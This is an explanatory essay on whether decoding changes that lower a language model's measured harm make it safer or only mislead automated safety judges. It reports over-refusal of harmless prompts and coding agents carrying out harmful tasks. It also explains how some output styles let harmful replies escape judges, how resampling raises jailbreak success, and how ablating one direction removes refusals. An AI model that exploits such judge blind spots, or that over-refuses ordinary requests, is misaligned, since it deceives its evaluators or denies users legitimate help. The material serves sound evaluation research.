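# Whether decoding changes that lower measured harm make a language model safer or only mislead the judge

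## How text is decoded and how harm is scored

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Decoding is the procedure that turns those probabilities into a reply. It picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again, repeating until the model emits an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. The weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout, so one model can give quite different replies to the same question depending on how its operators decode.

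Researchers test a model's safety by sending it harmful requests and having an automated judge label each reply harmful or not. Measured harm is the share of replies labeled harmful. It sometimes falls when researchers change only the decoding rule and keep the same weights, requests and judge. The model may be declining more of the requests, its replies may have collapsed into useless repetition, or it may still be producing harmful replies in a form that the judge fails to flag.

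In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write a reply as L(P; φ), where L is the system, P is the prompt, and φ is the configuration (the system prompt, temperature, decoding scheme and maximum length). A judge J then maps the reply and the prompt to 1 or 0. The decoding changes considered here alter only φ. Their effect on J's output depends on how they change the text and on what J bases its score on.

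### From logits to words

Inside the network, text passes through a stack of layers and comes out as a vector, the final hidden state. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, a linear readout then converts this vector into one number per token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be positive or negative and they don't sum to anything in particular, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, a paper on a text generator of 1.63 billion parameters, give the version with a temperature T:

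pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i. At T = 1 the formula is the plain softmax. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the token with the largest logit, and as T grows, all tokens approach equal probability.

A toy case shows the size of the effect. Suppose that only three tokens could open the reply to some harmful request, with the invented logits below. (Real vocabularies are far larger; CTRL's has roughly 250,000 tokens.)

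| Opening token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| I | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| Sorry | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

"Sorry" opens about one reply in sixty at the lowest temperature and nearly one in five at the highest. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so a different first word can lead to a different kind of answer. Temperature changes how often lower-ranked tokens are picked, but not the ranking itself. If "Sorry" had the largest logit, the same rise in temperature would make refusals rarer, so there is no general reason to expect a higher temperature to make replies safer or less safe.

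Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in the toy case it opens with "Sure" every time. Because it is deterministic, experiments that use it are easy to repeat. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) describe it as the dominant setup for testing how models hold up under attack. They object that operators of deployed chatbots mostly use sampling instead, partly to avoid repetitive answers.

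Two other common rules shorten the list of candidate tokens before one is drawn. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and samples from those. With k = 2 and T = 1, the toy distribution loses "Sorry", and "Sure" rises from 0.665 to 0.731. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens kept varies from step to step. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, it keeps only "Sure" and "I" in the toy example, because their probabilities sum to 0.91. At T = 2 they sum to only about 0.81, so "Sorry" is kept too.

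Holtzman and colleagues object to a fixed k because distributions differ so much in shape. When dozens of words would do equally well, a small k excludes good ones, and when one word is nearly certain, a large k includes unsuitable tokens, whose probabilities rescaling then increases. Truncation also affects safety because it can set the probability of a refusal, or of a harmful opening, to exactly zero at a given step.

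The repetition penalty works on the logits instead. Keskar and colleagues wanted near-greedy decoding without repeated phrases, so they divided the logit of every token that had already appeared by a constant θ, and found that θ of about 1.2 gave a good balance. If "Sure" has already appeared, its logit drops from 2 to 1.67 and its probability at T = 1 from 0.665 to 0.587. But dividing a negative logit by 1.2 brings it closer to zero, which makes the repeated token *more* likely. The version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) fixes this by dividing positive logits and multiplying negative ones, so that both go down. Even then, adding the same constant to every logit changes the penalty's strength, although it leaves the softmax itself unchanged.

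The frequency and presence penalties avoid that oddity by subtracting from a token's score. The frequency penalty subtracts an amount proportional to how many times the token has appeared, and the presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount if it has appeared at all. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) also stress, in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, that the frequency penalty grows with the count while the repetition penalty does not. None of these methods depends on what a token means, so a penalty meant to stop loops also makes it harder to reuse the name of a chemical or the word "cannot".

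Ginart and colleagues describe an industry-standard sampler that supports temperature, top-k, top-p and one of the penalties together, so a "decoding rule" is usually a combination of settings. Evaluations use different combinations. *RAS* (2026), which compares safety across versions of a model, decodes greedily and stops at 512 new tokens. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 440 unsafe instructions, mostly samples at temperature 0.7 with top-p at 1.0, which turns off top-p truncation, and allows 1,024 tokens.

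Some inference-time changes act before the model computes logits. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the network's internal activations while it runs. Reduced depth means running fewer layers or, in models that pass text through the same layers several times, fewer loops. Neither is a decoding rule, but both change the output without changing the weights, so a fall in measured harm after either one raises the same question of whether the model is safer or the judge has been misled.

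### What each kind of judge reads

Refusal-phrase matching is the measure that takes the least compute. A script searches the reply for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and counts the reply as a refusal if it finds one, regardless of the request. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) use a matcher of this kind, Dic-Judge, and count every reply without a listed phrase as a successful attack. This is a strong assumption, because a reply can be off topic without containing a refusal phrase, so Xu and colleagues add a second measure. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) still uses Dic-Judge, though to detect refusals of harmless requests.

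Toxicity classifiers also score the text on its own, but they measure its tone. The best known is Perspective API, a commercial moderation tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a passage rude or abusive. It is suited to detecting insults and slurs, but it can miss harmful text that is politely worded, such as instructions for committing fraud.

Guard models are language models fine-tuned to label content as safe or unsafe. Examples include Llama Guard, WildGuard, Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and the HarmBench classifier. When they score answers, they typically read the request and the reply together. This matters because a reply such as "Yes, about forty grams" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. Guard models usually output a single label without reasons, which makes them fast but makes their labels hard to dispute.

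The remaining approach is to have a general language model grade replies against a written rubric. The rubric can be very short, like the one in *RAS*, which has slots for the request and the response and assigns a 1 if the response contains content that can directly assist with the request and a 0 otherwise. (Xie and colleagues apply it with a small model they fine-tuned on human labels, so the line between guard models and rubric judges isn't sharp.) In Xu and colleagues' second measure, GPT-4 rates each reply from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, have the judge answer six yes-or-no questions: whether the reply refuses, is safe, is helpful, explains its decision, carries warnings, and respects the cultural cues in the prompt. With a rubric like that, a reply can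 count as safe without being a refusal, a distinction that a phrase matcher can't record.

A reply can open with "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this" and then politely supply everything the user asked for. The phrase matcher counts this reply as a refusal, and the toxicity classifier will probably pass it too, since nothing in it is abusive. A guard model or a rubric judge should flag it, if it works as intended. A decoding change that only made such openings more common would therefore lower the phrase matcher's harm score without changing the score from a working guard model or rubric judge.

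### Attack success rate, sensitivity and specificity

Measured harm is called the attack success rate when researchers chose or altered the prompts to elicit harmful answers. In the simplest version, it is the mean of the judge's labels, so if the judge outputs 1 for 30 of 100 replies, the rate is 0.30.

Some studies instead draw several replies per prompt and count the prompt as broken if any of them succeeds, so their success rates are not comparable with rates based on a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that if a single reply succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent replies succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 0.01 and K = 392, that is 0.98. Greedy decoding returns the same reply on every attempt, so repeated draws do not raise its success rate.

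Neither version measures how often replies are actually harmful. The true harm rate is the share of outputs that careful human readers would call harmful by a stated standard. The standard has to come first, because a judge can't be right or wrong without one. It also has to be sensible. Chouldechova and colleagues note that "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'" would be a perfectly precise standard but a worthless one. Xie and colleagues use a more useful standard, under which a reply fulfils a request if it provides substantial content that directly assists with it, even if disclaimers or apologies surround that content. Everything else counts as refusal, including a reply that says "Sure, here is my response" with nothing usable after it. Refusal rates from that benchmark therefore also include nonsense replies.

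Given a standard, two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge flags; the rest are its misses. Specificity is the share of truly harmless outputs that it passes. If the true harm rate is h, then on average

measured harm = sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h)

Chouldechova and colleagues derive this in terms of true and false positive rates, and illustrate it with two equally unsafe systems. Half of each system's outputs are harmful, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each system's outputs correctly, yet the expected attack success rate is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system's text, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second's. The gap arises entirely because the judge misses more harmful outputs from the first system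 and wrongly flags more harmless ones from the second.

They have in mind two different models. But one model under two decoding rules is also two sources of text for the judge, and the judge's sensitivity may differ between them. Measured harm can therefore fall while h stays the same.

### The meaning of "safer"

As a working definition, a decoding change makes a model safer if fewer harmful answers reach users, the reduction holds under reasonable changes of settings or judge, and the model still answers harmless requests.

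The first condition is about the true harm rate, so a lower score is evidence that the condition is met, but not proof. A model can meet it either by refusing outright or by engaging with the request and offering something safe.

The second condition guards against results that depend on a single judge or decoding setting. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting several popular judges and having people check a small sample, perhaps 100 outputs, for every new attack or defence, because a new method can produce text unlike anything in the judge's training data. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* follows the first part of this advice by having three additional judges label the same 467 replies to harmful requests. Results should also be checked across decoding settings, since a gain that appears under greedy decoding but disappears at the temperature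 users get does not protect them. Almost any effect disappears at some extreme temperature, so the "reasonable" range is roughly the one in which the model would still be worth deploying.

The third condition is needed because the first two are too easy to meet without it. A model that returned an empty string to every request would have a true harm rate of zero under any settings, and any competent judge would score it that way. Xu and colleagues therefore list helpfulness to ordinary users among the requirements for a decoding defence. Beyer and colleagues argue that researchers should always evaluate safety together with over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Their example of a good test prompt asks how to stab a balloon to make it pop.

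## Three different reasons a harm score can fall

Each term in the formula that links measured harm to the true harm rate corresponds to a different way the score can fall.

### The formula for measured harm

Write q for measured harm, p for the true harm rate (the earlier h, and unrelated to the p of top-p sampling), Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Suppose a model gives N answers. Then pN of them are harmful, and the judge flags a share Se of those, which makes Se·p·N correct flags. The remaining (1 − p)N answers are harmless. The judge passes a share Sp of them and wrongly flags the rest, which adds (1 − Sp)(1 − p)N false alarms. Every flag is either correct or a false alarm, so adding the two counts and dividing by N gives the earlier formula in shorter notation:

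q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

If Se and Sp are the judge's rates on these exact answers, this holds by definition. If they come from other answers, it holds only on average, and only if the judge errs at the same rates on both sets.

The formula predates language models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the "classical misclassification relationship". In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) credit Rogan and Gladen, who showed in 1978 how to recover the true share of positives from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues warn that some reported improvements in language models may be due to judge error rather than real gains.

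Collecting the terms in p gives a second form:

q = (Se + Sp − 1)·p + (1 − Sp)

The bracket is Youden's J, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes as a standard summary of test quality. J determines how much the score changes when the true rate changes. When J = 1 the two change by the same amount, and when J = 0 the score equals 1 − Sp however harmful the model is. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, includes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing. Without human labels, such a result can't be used to bound the true defect rate.

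So q falls when p or Se falls. It also falls when Sp rises, but only slightly if the judge already seldom raises false alarms.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are all invented. A model gives 1,000 answers to a set of harmful requests. Of these, 300 are harmful and 700 are refusals or safe replies. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so it flags 270 harmful answers and 35 harmless ones, and measured harm is 30.5 per cent. Someone then changes the decoding rule and runs the same requests again. In each case below, the change affects 120 of the 300 harmful answers.

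In case A, the 120 answers become repetitive but stay harmful. A dangerous recipe might now repeat each step three times, which makes it tedious to read but no less usable. The judge flags only 48 of these answers, a sensitivity of 0.40. It also flags 162 of the 180 unchanged harmful answers and the same 35 harmless ones, so measured harm drops to 24.5 per cent. The true harm rate is still 30 per cent, but the judge's overall sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.70. This is judge evasion, a term that here implies no intent.

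In case B, the change breaks 40 per cent of all answers, whatever they contain, turning 120 harmful answers and 280 harmless ones into useless loops. The judge flags 162 of the 180 harmful answers that remain and 5 per cent (41) of the other 820, which are harmless, so measured harm is 20.3 per cent.

In case C, the 120 harmful answers become clear refusals. Everything else stays the same, including the model's replies to harmless requests. The judge again grades 180 harmful answers and 820 harmless ones, and measured harm is again 20.3 per cent.

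| | Before | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 300 | 300 | 180 | 180 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 270 | 210 | 162 | 162 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 35 | 35 | 41 | 41 |
| Measured harm | 30.5% | 24.5% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| Harmful answers among those passed | 30 of 695 | 90 of 755 | 18 of 797 | 18 of 797 |

We can get these totals faster from the change in expected flags per answer. A harmful answer that becomes harmless lowers the expected number of flags by 0.85, because the judge flags harmful answers at a rate of 0.90 and harmless ones at 0.05. A harmful answer that only becomes repetitive lowers it by 0.50. The six-point drop in case A could therefore just as well have come from about 71 genuine refusals.

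Case A also changes the direction of the judge's error. Lee and colleagues show that a judge overstates the true rate when that rate is below (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp) and understates it above that threshold. In Case A, the threshold falls from 33 per cent to 14 per cent. If the true rate is 30 per cent, the judge overstates harm by 0.5 percentage points before the change and understates it by 5.5 afterwards.

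Case B assumes that the judge scores a useless loop as harmless, which may well be wrong. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on tasks such as multiple-choice science questions, where the right output is a single letter. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with single characters too. Llama Guard marked many of these replies unsafe, even though a single character is no help to anyone. Fine-tuning changes the weights rather than the decoding, but in both cases the judge has to score text that no longer works as an answer.

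In case B of the invented example, the 600 unbroken answers produce 183 flags. If the judge flags a share f of the 400 broken ones, measured harm is 0.183 + 0.4f. This is 20.3 per cent at f = 0.05, as in the table, and 30.5 per cent at f = 0.305, where the score no longer falls. If f is higher than that, the score rises even though 120 harmful answers have gone. Indiscriminate breakage lowers the score only if the judge flags broken text less often than it flagged the original mixture.

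### What tells the cases apart

Case A is visible only in the answers that the judge passed, of which 4.3 per cent were harmful before the change and 11.9 per cent after it. Someone who read 100 passed answers would expect to find about 12 harmful ones instead of 4, a difference just large enough to notice. Reading the flagged answers would barely help, since 89 per cent were harmful before the change and 86 per cent after it.

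*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit of safety judges against 6,642 human labels, and raises the possibility that a model looks robust because its style of response leads judges to miss harmful content. However, the human labelers saw only outputs that an initial judge had already marked harmful. Most of the rest were refusals or irrelevant text, and labeling them would have used up the budget. That choice made sense for studying false alarms, the audit's main concern, but it means the audit can't count the harmful answers that the initial judge missed.

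Cases B and C have the same harm score, but a human reader can tell them apart by checking whether the passed answers are loops or refusals. Automated labels are less dependable, and a control experiment in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly they can mislead. The paper is mainly about models that pass text through the same layers several times. For comparison, Azizi and colleagues also ran an ordinary model, Qwen3-1.7B, using only a quarter of its layers and leaving its weights unchanged.

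| Qwen3-1.7B | All layers | A quarter of the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts that got real help | 0.089 | 0.047 |
| Refusal rate, harmful prompts | 0.803 | 0.953 |
| Refusal rate, harmless prompts | 0.053 | 0.994 |
| Grade-school maths problems solved | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The results on harmless prompts and maths show that the model had stopped working. On harmful prompts alone, this looks like case C, because harmful help fell by almost half and measured refusals rose. But Azizi and colleagues say the model neither refuses nor helps, so most of those "refusals" can't have been refusals in any useful sense. The safety figures also exclude answers that failed a test for repeated words, so that test didn't catch the collapse either.

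The refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, fell from 0.750 to −0.041. The gap is zero for a model that refuses everything and also for one that refuses nothing.

Harmless-request controls, which apply the same change to ordinary prompts, are still necessary when the refusals are real. In another experiment, Azizi and colleagues trained one of the looped models, Ouro-1.4B, to refuse harmful requests, using two versions of the training, both of which changed the weights. When they ran the trained models at one loop instead of four, harmful help was 0.009 for one version and 0.008 for the other, so a harm judge would rate them about equal. But the first refused 86.5 per cent of harmless prompts and the second 58.5 per cent. Neither is close to case C, but the difference, which the harm scores don't show, would matter a good deal to anyone with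 an ordinary question.

### Does a broken answer count as a safe one?

The argument for counting case B as safety is that someone asked for something dangerous and received nothing they could use. If safety is about what reaches people, the 120 loops in case B did as much good as the 120 refusals in case C. Judging outputs rather than refusals is a respectable position. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), for instance, evaluates models by whether the output is safe, whether or not the model declined. A loop with no harmful content passes that standard.

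Some developers have even made broken text a design goal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models so that the internal states behind harmful outputs shift towards "incoherent or refusal representations". For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent, while the score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. The size of the safety gain is a little uncertain, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that the garbled output such models produce may make judges less accurate. Still, a model that produces gibberish only when someone asks for a weapon can reasonably be called safer.

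Zou and colleagues trained on one set of examples that should trigger the breakage and another whose internal states should stay unchanged. Case B has no equivalent of that second set. The decoding change breaks answers at random, whether or not they are harmful.

One objection to counting case B as safety is that the weights can still produce the harmful answer, so another sample may bring it back. Suppose that in the invented example each draw breaks independently, and that people who get a loop ask once more. Both replies break with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so 252 of the original 300 harmful answers get through, and one retry removes most of the apparent protection. Greedy decoding would return the same loop each time, but rewording the request or changing a setting might have the same effect as a second draw.

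Real models can also look very different after repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 unaltered prompts from an earlier jailbreak study and sampled 50 replies to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2.0. For 83 per cent of the prompts, the judge counted at least one reply as a successful jailbreak. The earlier study had reported 31 per cent from single replies. The gap overstates the danger somewhat, because the studies used different judges, many of the prompts ask for nothing very harmful, and sampling 50 replies makes at least one false positive more likely. Still, it shows that a single reply per prompt is weak evidence of what a model will produce for someone who keeps trying.

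This objection also applies to case C, because a refusal leaves the ability in the weights too. When Azizi and colleagues removed a single direction from the internal state of Ouro-1.4B at full depth, its refusal rate on harmful prompts dropped from 0.950 to 0.130 and its rate of harmful help rose from 0.050 to 0.850. If broken answers don't count as safer because the ability survives, then most refusals don't either, and hardly any inference-time change would count as making a model safer.

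The cases do differ in who wants to undo the change. An operator whose chatbot loops on 40 per cent of requests will fix it because customers will complain, and the fix will bring back the harmful answers along with the useful ones. Refusals that don't affect ordinary users create no such pressure.

Harm scores can also rise as models get better. In *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, some agents avoided harm mainly because they failed to find any workable way to do the task. The rate of such failures fell from 26.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 to 13.8 per cent for the later DeepSeek-V3.2, while the rate of harmful execution rose from 72.4 to 79.6 per cent. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that reason over several images, where better understanding of the prompt went with a higher attack success rate. Both papers compare different models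 rather than different settings of one model, so they are only suggestive about decoding changes, but they make it look unwise to rely on incompetence as a safeguard.

The other serious objection is that people with harmless requests get worse answers too. In case B, someone asking for help with a tax form has the same 40 per cent chance of getting a useless loop as someone asking for help with a fraud. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in its 2026 constitution for Claude, a document describing how it wants the models to behave, that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", and it treats the risk of excessive caution as being as real as the risk of harm. Anthropic sells a chatbot, so it has commercial reasons to take this view, but the earlier example of a model that returns only empty strings supports the view independently.

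Case B is therefore best described as a real reduction in harm that lasts only as long as the decoding setting is in place and comes from making the model worse. It doesn't make the model safer, because a safer model must still answer harmless requests. A decoding change that broke only the model's answers to harmful requests could count as making it safer, if the effect persisted when requests were retried or the setting changed.

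### When one change does all three

A real decoding change may combine these cases. A stronger repetition penalty could garble some harmful answers, turn others into refusals, and leave the rest harmful but oddly worded. Suppose that, in the invented example, each of these happens to 40 harmful answers, and that the judge's error rates on each kind of text are as before. The refusals remove 34 expected flags, the garbled answers another 34, and the oddly worded harmful answers 20. Measured harm falls by 8.8 points to 21.7 per cent, with 3.4 points coming from refusals, 3.4 from garbling and 2.0 from the judge missing more harmful answers. It is useful to know how much of the drop each effect explains, which can't be worked out from the total alone.

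Researchers also cannot correct the score with the judge's old error rates. In case A, this would give an estimate of 22.9 per cent when the true harm rate is 30 per cent, because the judge's sensitivity has changed.

The shares also depend on the standard of harm. For example, a reply might give the first step of a dangerous procedure and then repeat it until the length limit. The labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice, so they might well have called this reply harmful. A judge that scored it harmless would then have missed a harmful answer, as in case A. Under the stricter SORRY-Bench standard, the same reply is probably harmless, so it would belong with the useless loops of case B.

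Azizi and colleagues' control experiment includes a setting where breakage and refusal seem to occur together. When Qwen3-1.7B used three quarters of its layers, only 57 of its 260 answers to harmful prompts passed the repetition filter. One of those 57 (1.8 per cent) gave real help, the model's lowest rate at any depth in that comparison. Among the answers that passed, the model refused 96.5 per cent of harmful prompts and 55.6 per cent of harmless ones, which suggests that it could still partly tell them apart. But only 18 answers to harmless prompts passed, too few to establish how much of that ability was left.

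## Why decoding produces repetition and how it is measured

In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues measured repetition in the paper that introduced top-p sampling. They gave GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters, the opening words of web pages and let it continue each one for up to 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 passages and called a passage repetitive if it ended in a phrase of two or more tokens that occurred at least three times.

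| Source of the text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Sampling with no truncation | 0.22% | 22.73 |

Beam search tracks several partial texts at once and returns the most probable one it finds. Given a news story about unicorns in the Andes, it kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. A perplexity of 12 means that the text was, on average, as unpredictable as if each token had been drawn from 12 equally likely options.

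Greedy decoding and beam search both look for text that the model rates as probable, and they find text far more probable than what people write. A better search would therefore take the output further from human writing. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this gap is a property of language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious and so keep using words that a model would not rank first. Top-p sampling brought both repetition and perplexity close to the levels in human text.

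### How a loop starts and locks

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind SafeDecoding, measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and fed the results to a model with 750 million parameters. They recorded the probability of each token in every copy.

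Their example is "I love oranges." The first time, many words could follow "I love", so "oranges" has a modest probability. If "I love" comes up again, the context already has "oranges" after it, so the probability rises. After one earlier copy, over 90 per cent of tokens were more probable than the first time. Further copies raised the average probability almost steadily until it levelled off. Once the next token of the loop is the most probable one at every position, greedy decoding cannot leave the loop.

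Even the random strings showed the effect, but probability rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with, the kind that greedy decoding produces. Human writers hardly ever repeat a sentence consecutively. Xu and colleagues found that consecutive repeated sentences made up 0.02 per cent of their Wikipedia text.

Sampling from the full distribution can end a repetition loop, because the model may draw any other token with a probability above zero. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, show that truncation can remove this possibility. A position locks when the sampler can choose only the loop's next token. Under top-p with a threshold above one half, this happens exactly when that token's probability reaches the threshold. Suppose a loop is ten tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.92. Without truncation, the model completes another copy with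 probability 0.92¹⁰, or about 0.43, so the loop will probably end soon. With top-p at 0.9, the loop token alone meets the threshold at every step, so the sampler discards all the alternatives and the probability of another copy becomes 1.

Chen and Wang tested this on eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, repeating sentences and short structured passages up to 200 times. With top-p at 0.9, between 71 and 100 per cent of the passages, depending on the model, stayed locked through the last ten repetitions measured, while none did without truncation. The passages were already repeated at the start, so these figures show how hard a loop is to leave, not how often one begins.

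A loop can also fill a reply without being locked, because a very small chance of escape at each step can have nearly the same result as none. In a separate test, Chen and Wang asked two models for structured output such as tables and lists, 360 times each, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At temperature 0.6 without truncation, 53 replies from Qwen3-4B and 40 from Llama-3.1-8B looped until they reached the limit. With the developers' recommended settings, which include truncation, the counts were somewhat higher, at 59 and 54.

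### Where the tendency comes from

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) attributes repetition to the training objective. Maximum-likelihood training raises the probability of each next word in human text. It doesn't train the model on its own output, where small errors accumulate, and it gives no special weight to which word ranks first, though greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked word. In greedy continuations from the paper's model, 43 per cent of the n-word sequences were repeats, against 0.5 per cent in human text. The model also favoured repetition when predicting a single next word after human text. Its top choice had appeared in the preceding 128 words 62 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the true next word.

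Their remedy adds a penalty of −log(1 − p(c)) to the training loss for each unwanted token c, such as one that would repeat an earlier phrase. The penalty grows as the model assigns c more probability. Training with it reduced repetition without worsening perplexity, which is fair evidence that the training objective affects repetition.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue that the training data matter more than the training objective. They sorted each of five text collections by how repetitive the documents were, split it into six parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. The more repetitive the part, the more repetitive the model's output. They then trained models on whole collections while randomly hiding repeated phrases from attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier words. On Wikipedia text, the share of repeated four-word sequences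 in greedy output fell from 32.64 to 2.14 per cent. Hiding the same number of random words lowered it only to 22.66 per cent. All of these models were trained by maximum likelihood, so Li and colleagues conclude that the objective may not be the most important cause of repetition.

That experiment is less decisive than it looks, because it left the repetitions in the data and stopped the model from using them. It may therefore have worked by preventing the model from learning to copy. Some of that copying was useful, since perplexity on real text worsened from 21.98 to 28.26.

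Differences in training data help explain why chat models loop less than GPT-2 did. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, the share of repeated word pairs in its output fell from 47.79 to 15.08 per cent. Fine-tuning on more repetitive instruction data, built from Wikipedia, raised it to 54.10 per cent, so instruction tuning alone was evidently not enough to reduce repetition.

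Other researchers have looked for the components that do the copying. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, made Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, produce the same loops in two ways. They first gave it 16,000 snippets of human text and kept the 82 per cent after which greedy decoding fell into a loop. They then showed the model each looping phrase twice, which encourages it to copy the phrase again.

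The output was the same in both conditions, but the internal activity differed. After human text, the loop was highly probable from the start, and many attention heads (the separate units of the attention mechanism) each contributed a little. After the copying prompt, the probability started low and rose sharply around the second copy. A few heads contributed most of the effect, and some lowered the probability. Two heads were active in both conditions. After human text, they peaked only once the context contained two copies, so a loop that starts for some other reason may later trigger the copying mechanism as well.

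This is decent evidence for more than one mechanism, but it comes from small models, and Mahaut and Franzon measured what the heads contributed without switching them off. They also picked the human snippets because loops followed them, which could explain some of the early confidence. Mahaut and Franzon cite Hiraoka and Inui, who found individual "repetition neurons" whose activation increases with each cycle, but that increase could be a response to the repetition rather than a cause of it.

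*DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that transcribe scanned documents, reviewed much of this literature and concluded that repetition has no single root cause. The proposed explanations are mostly compatible. A model could learn to copy because copying helps it predict its training data, use particular attention heads to do so, and repeat itself only when the decoding rule keeps choosing the most likely token.

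### Looping in reasoning models

Repetition returned with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (December 2025), sampling 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

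All the models looped at low temperature. Versions of Qwen trained on another model's reasoning looped 76 per cent of the time with 1.5 billion parameters and 37 per cent with 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of greedy responses, while QwQ-32B, the teacher model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4 per cent. A perfect copy would loop no more than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning. Hard problems also caused more loops than easy ones, with rates of 51 and 13 per cent for OpenThinker3-1.5B.

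Pipis and colleagues show how such an error can arise. Suppose that the teacher takes the correct next step 70 per cent of the time and returns to an earlier step the other 30 per cent. A student that can't tell the correct step from four wrong ones spreads the 70 per cent over all five, at 14 per cent each. Going back is now its most probable action, so greedy decoding picks it every time. The researchers confirmed that small networks behave this way on an artificial path-finding task. They also describe a second cause, in which a model makes the same small mistake whenever it returns to a similar decision. Raising the temperature reduced looping, but the students' responses stayed longer than the teacher's, so the researchers call temperature a stopgap.

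*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced LoopBench, a set of 700 arithmetic and logic tasks chosen to provoke loops. One distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters looped on 62 per cent of them, compared with 6.67 per cent of contest problems. Closed models from 2025 looped much less often. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, looped on 4.71 per cent with its reasoning mode on. Before a loop, some models restated the same idea in different words. At the start of the loop, the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero.

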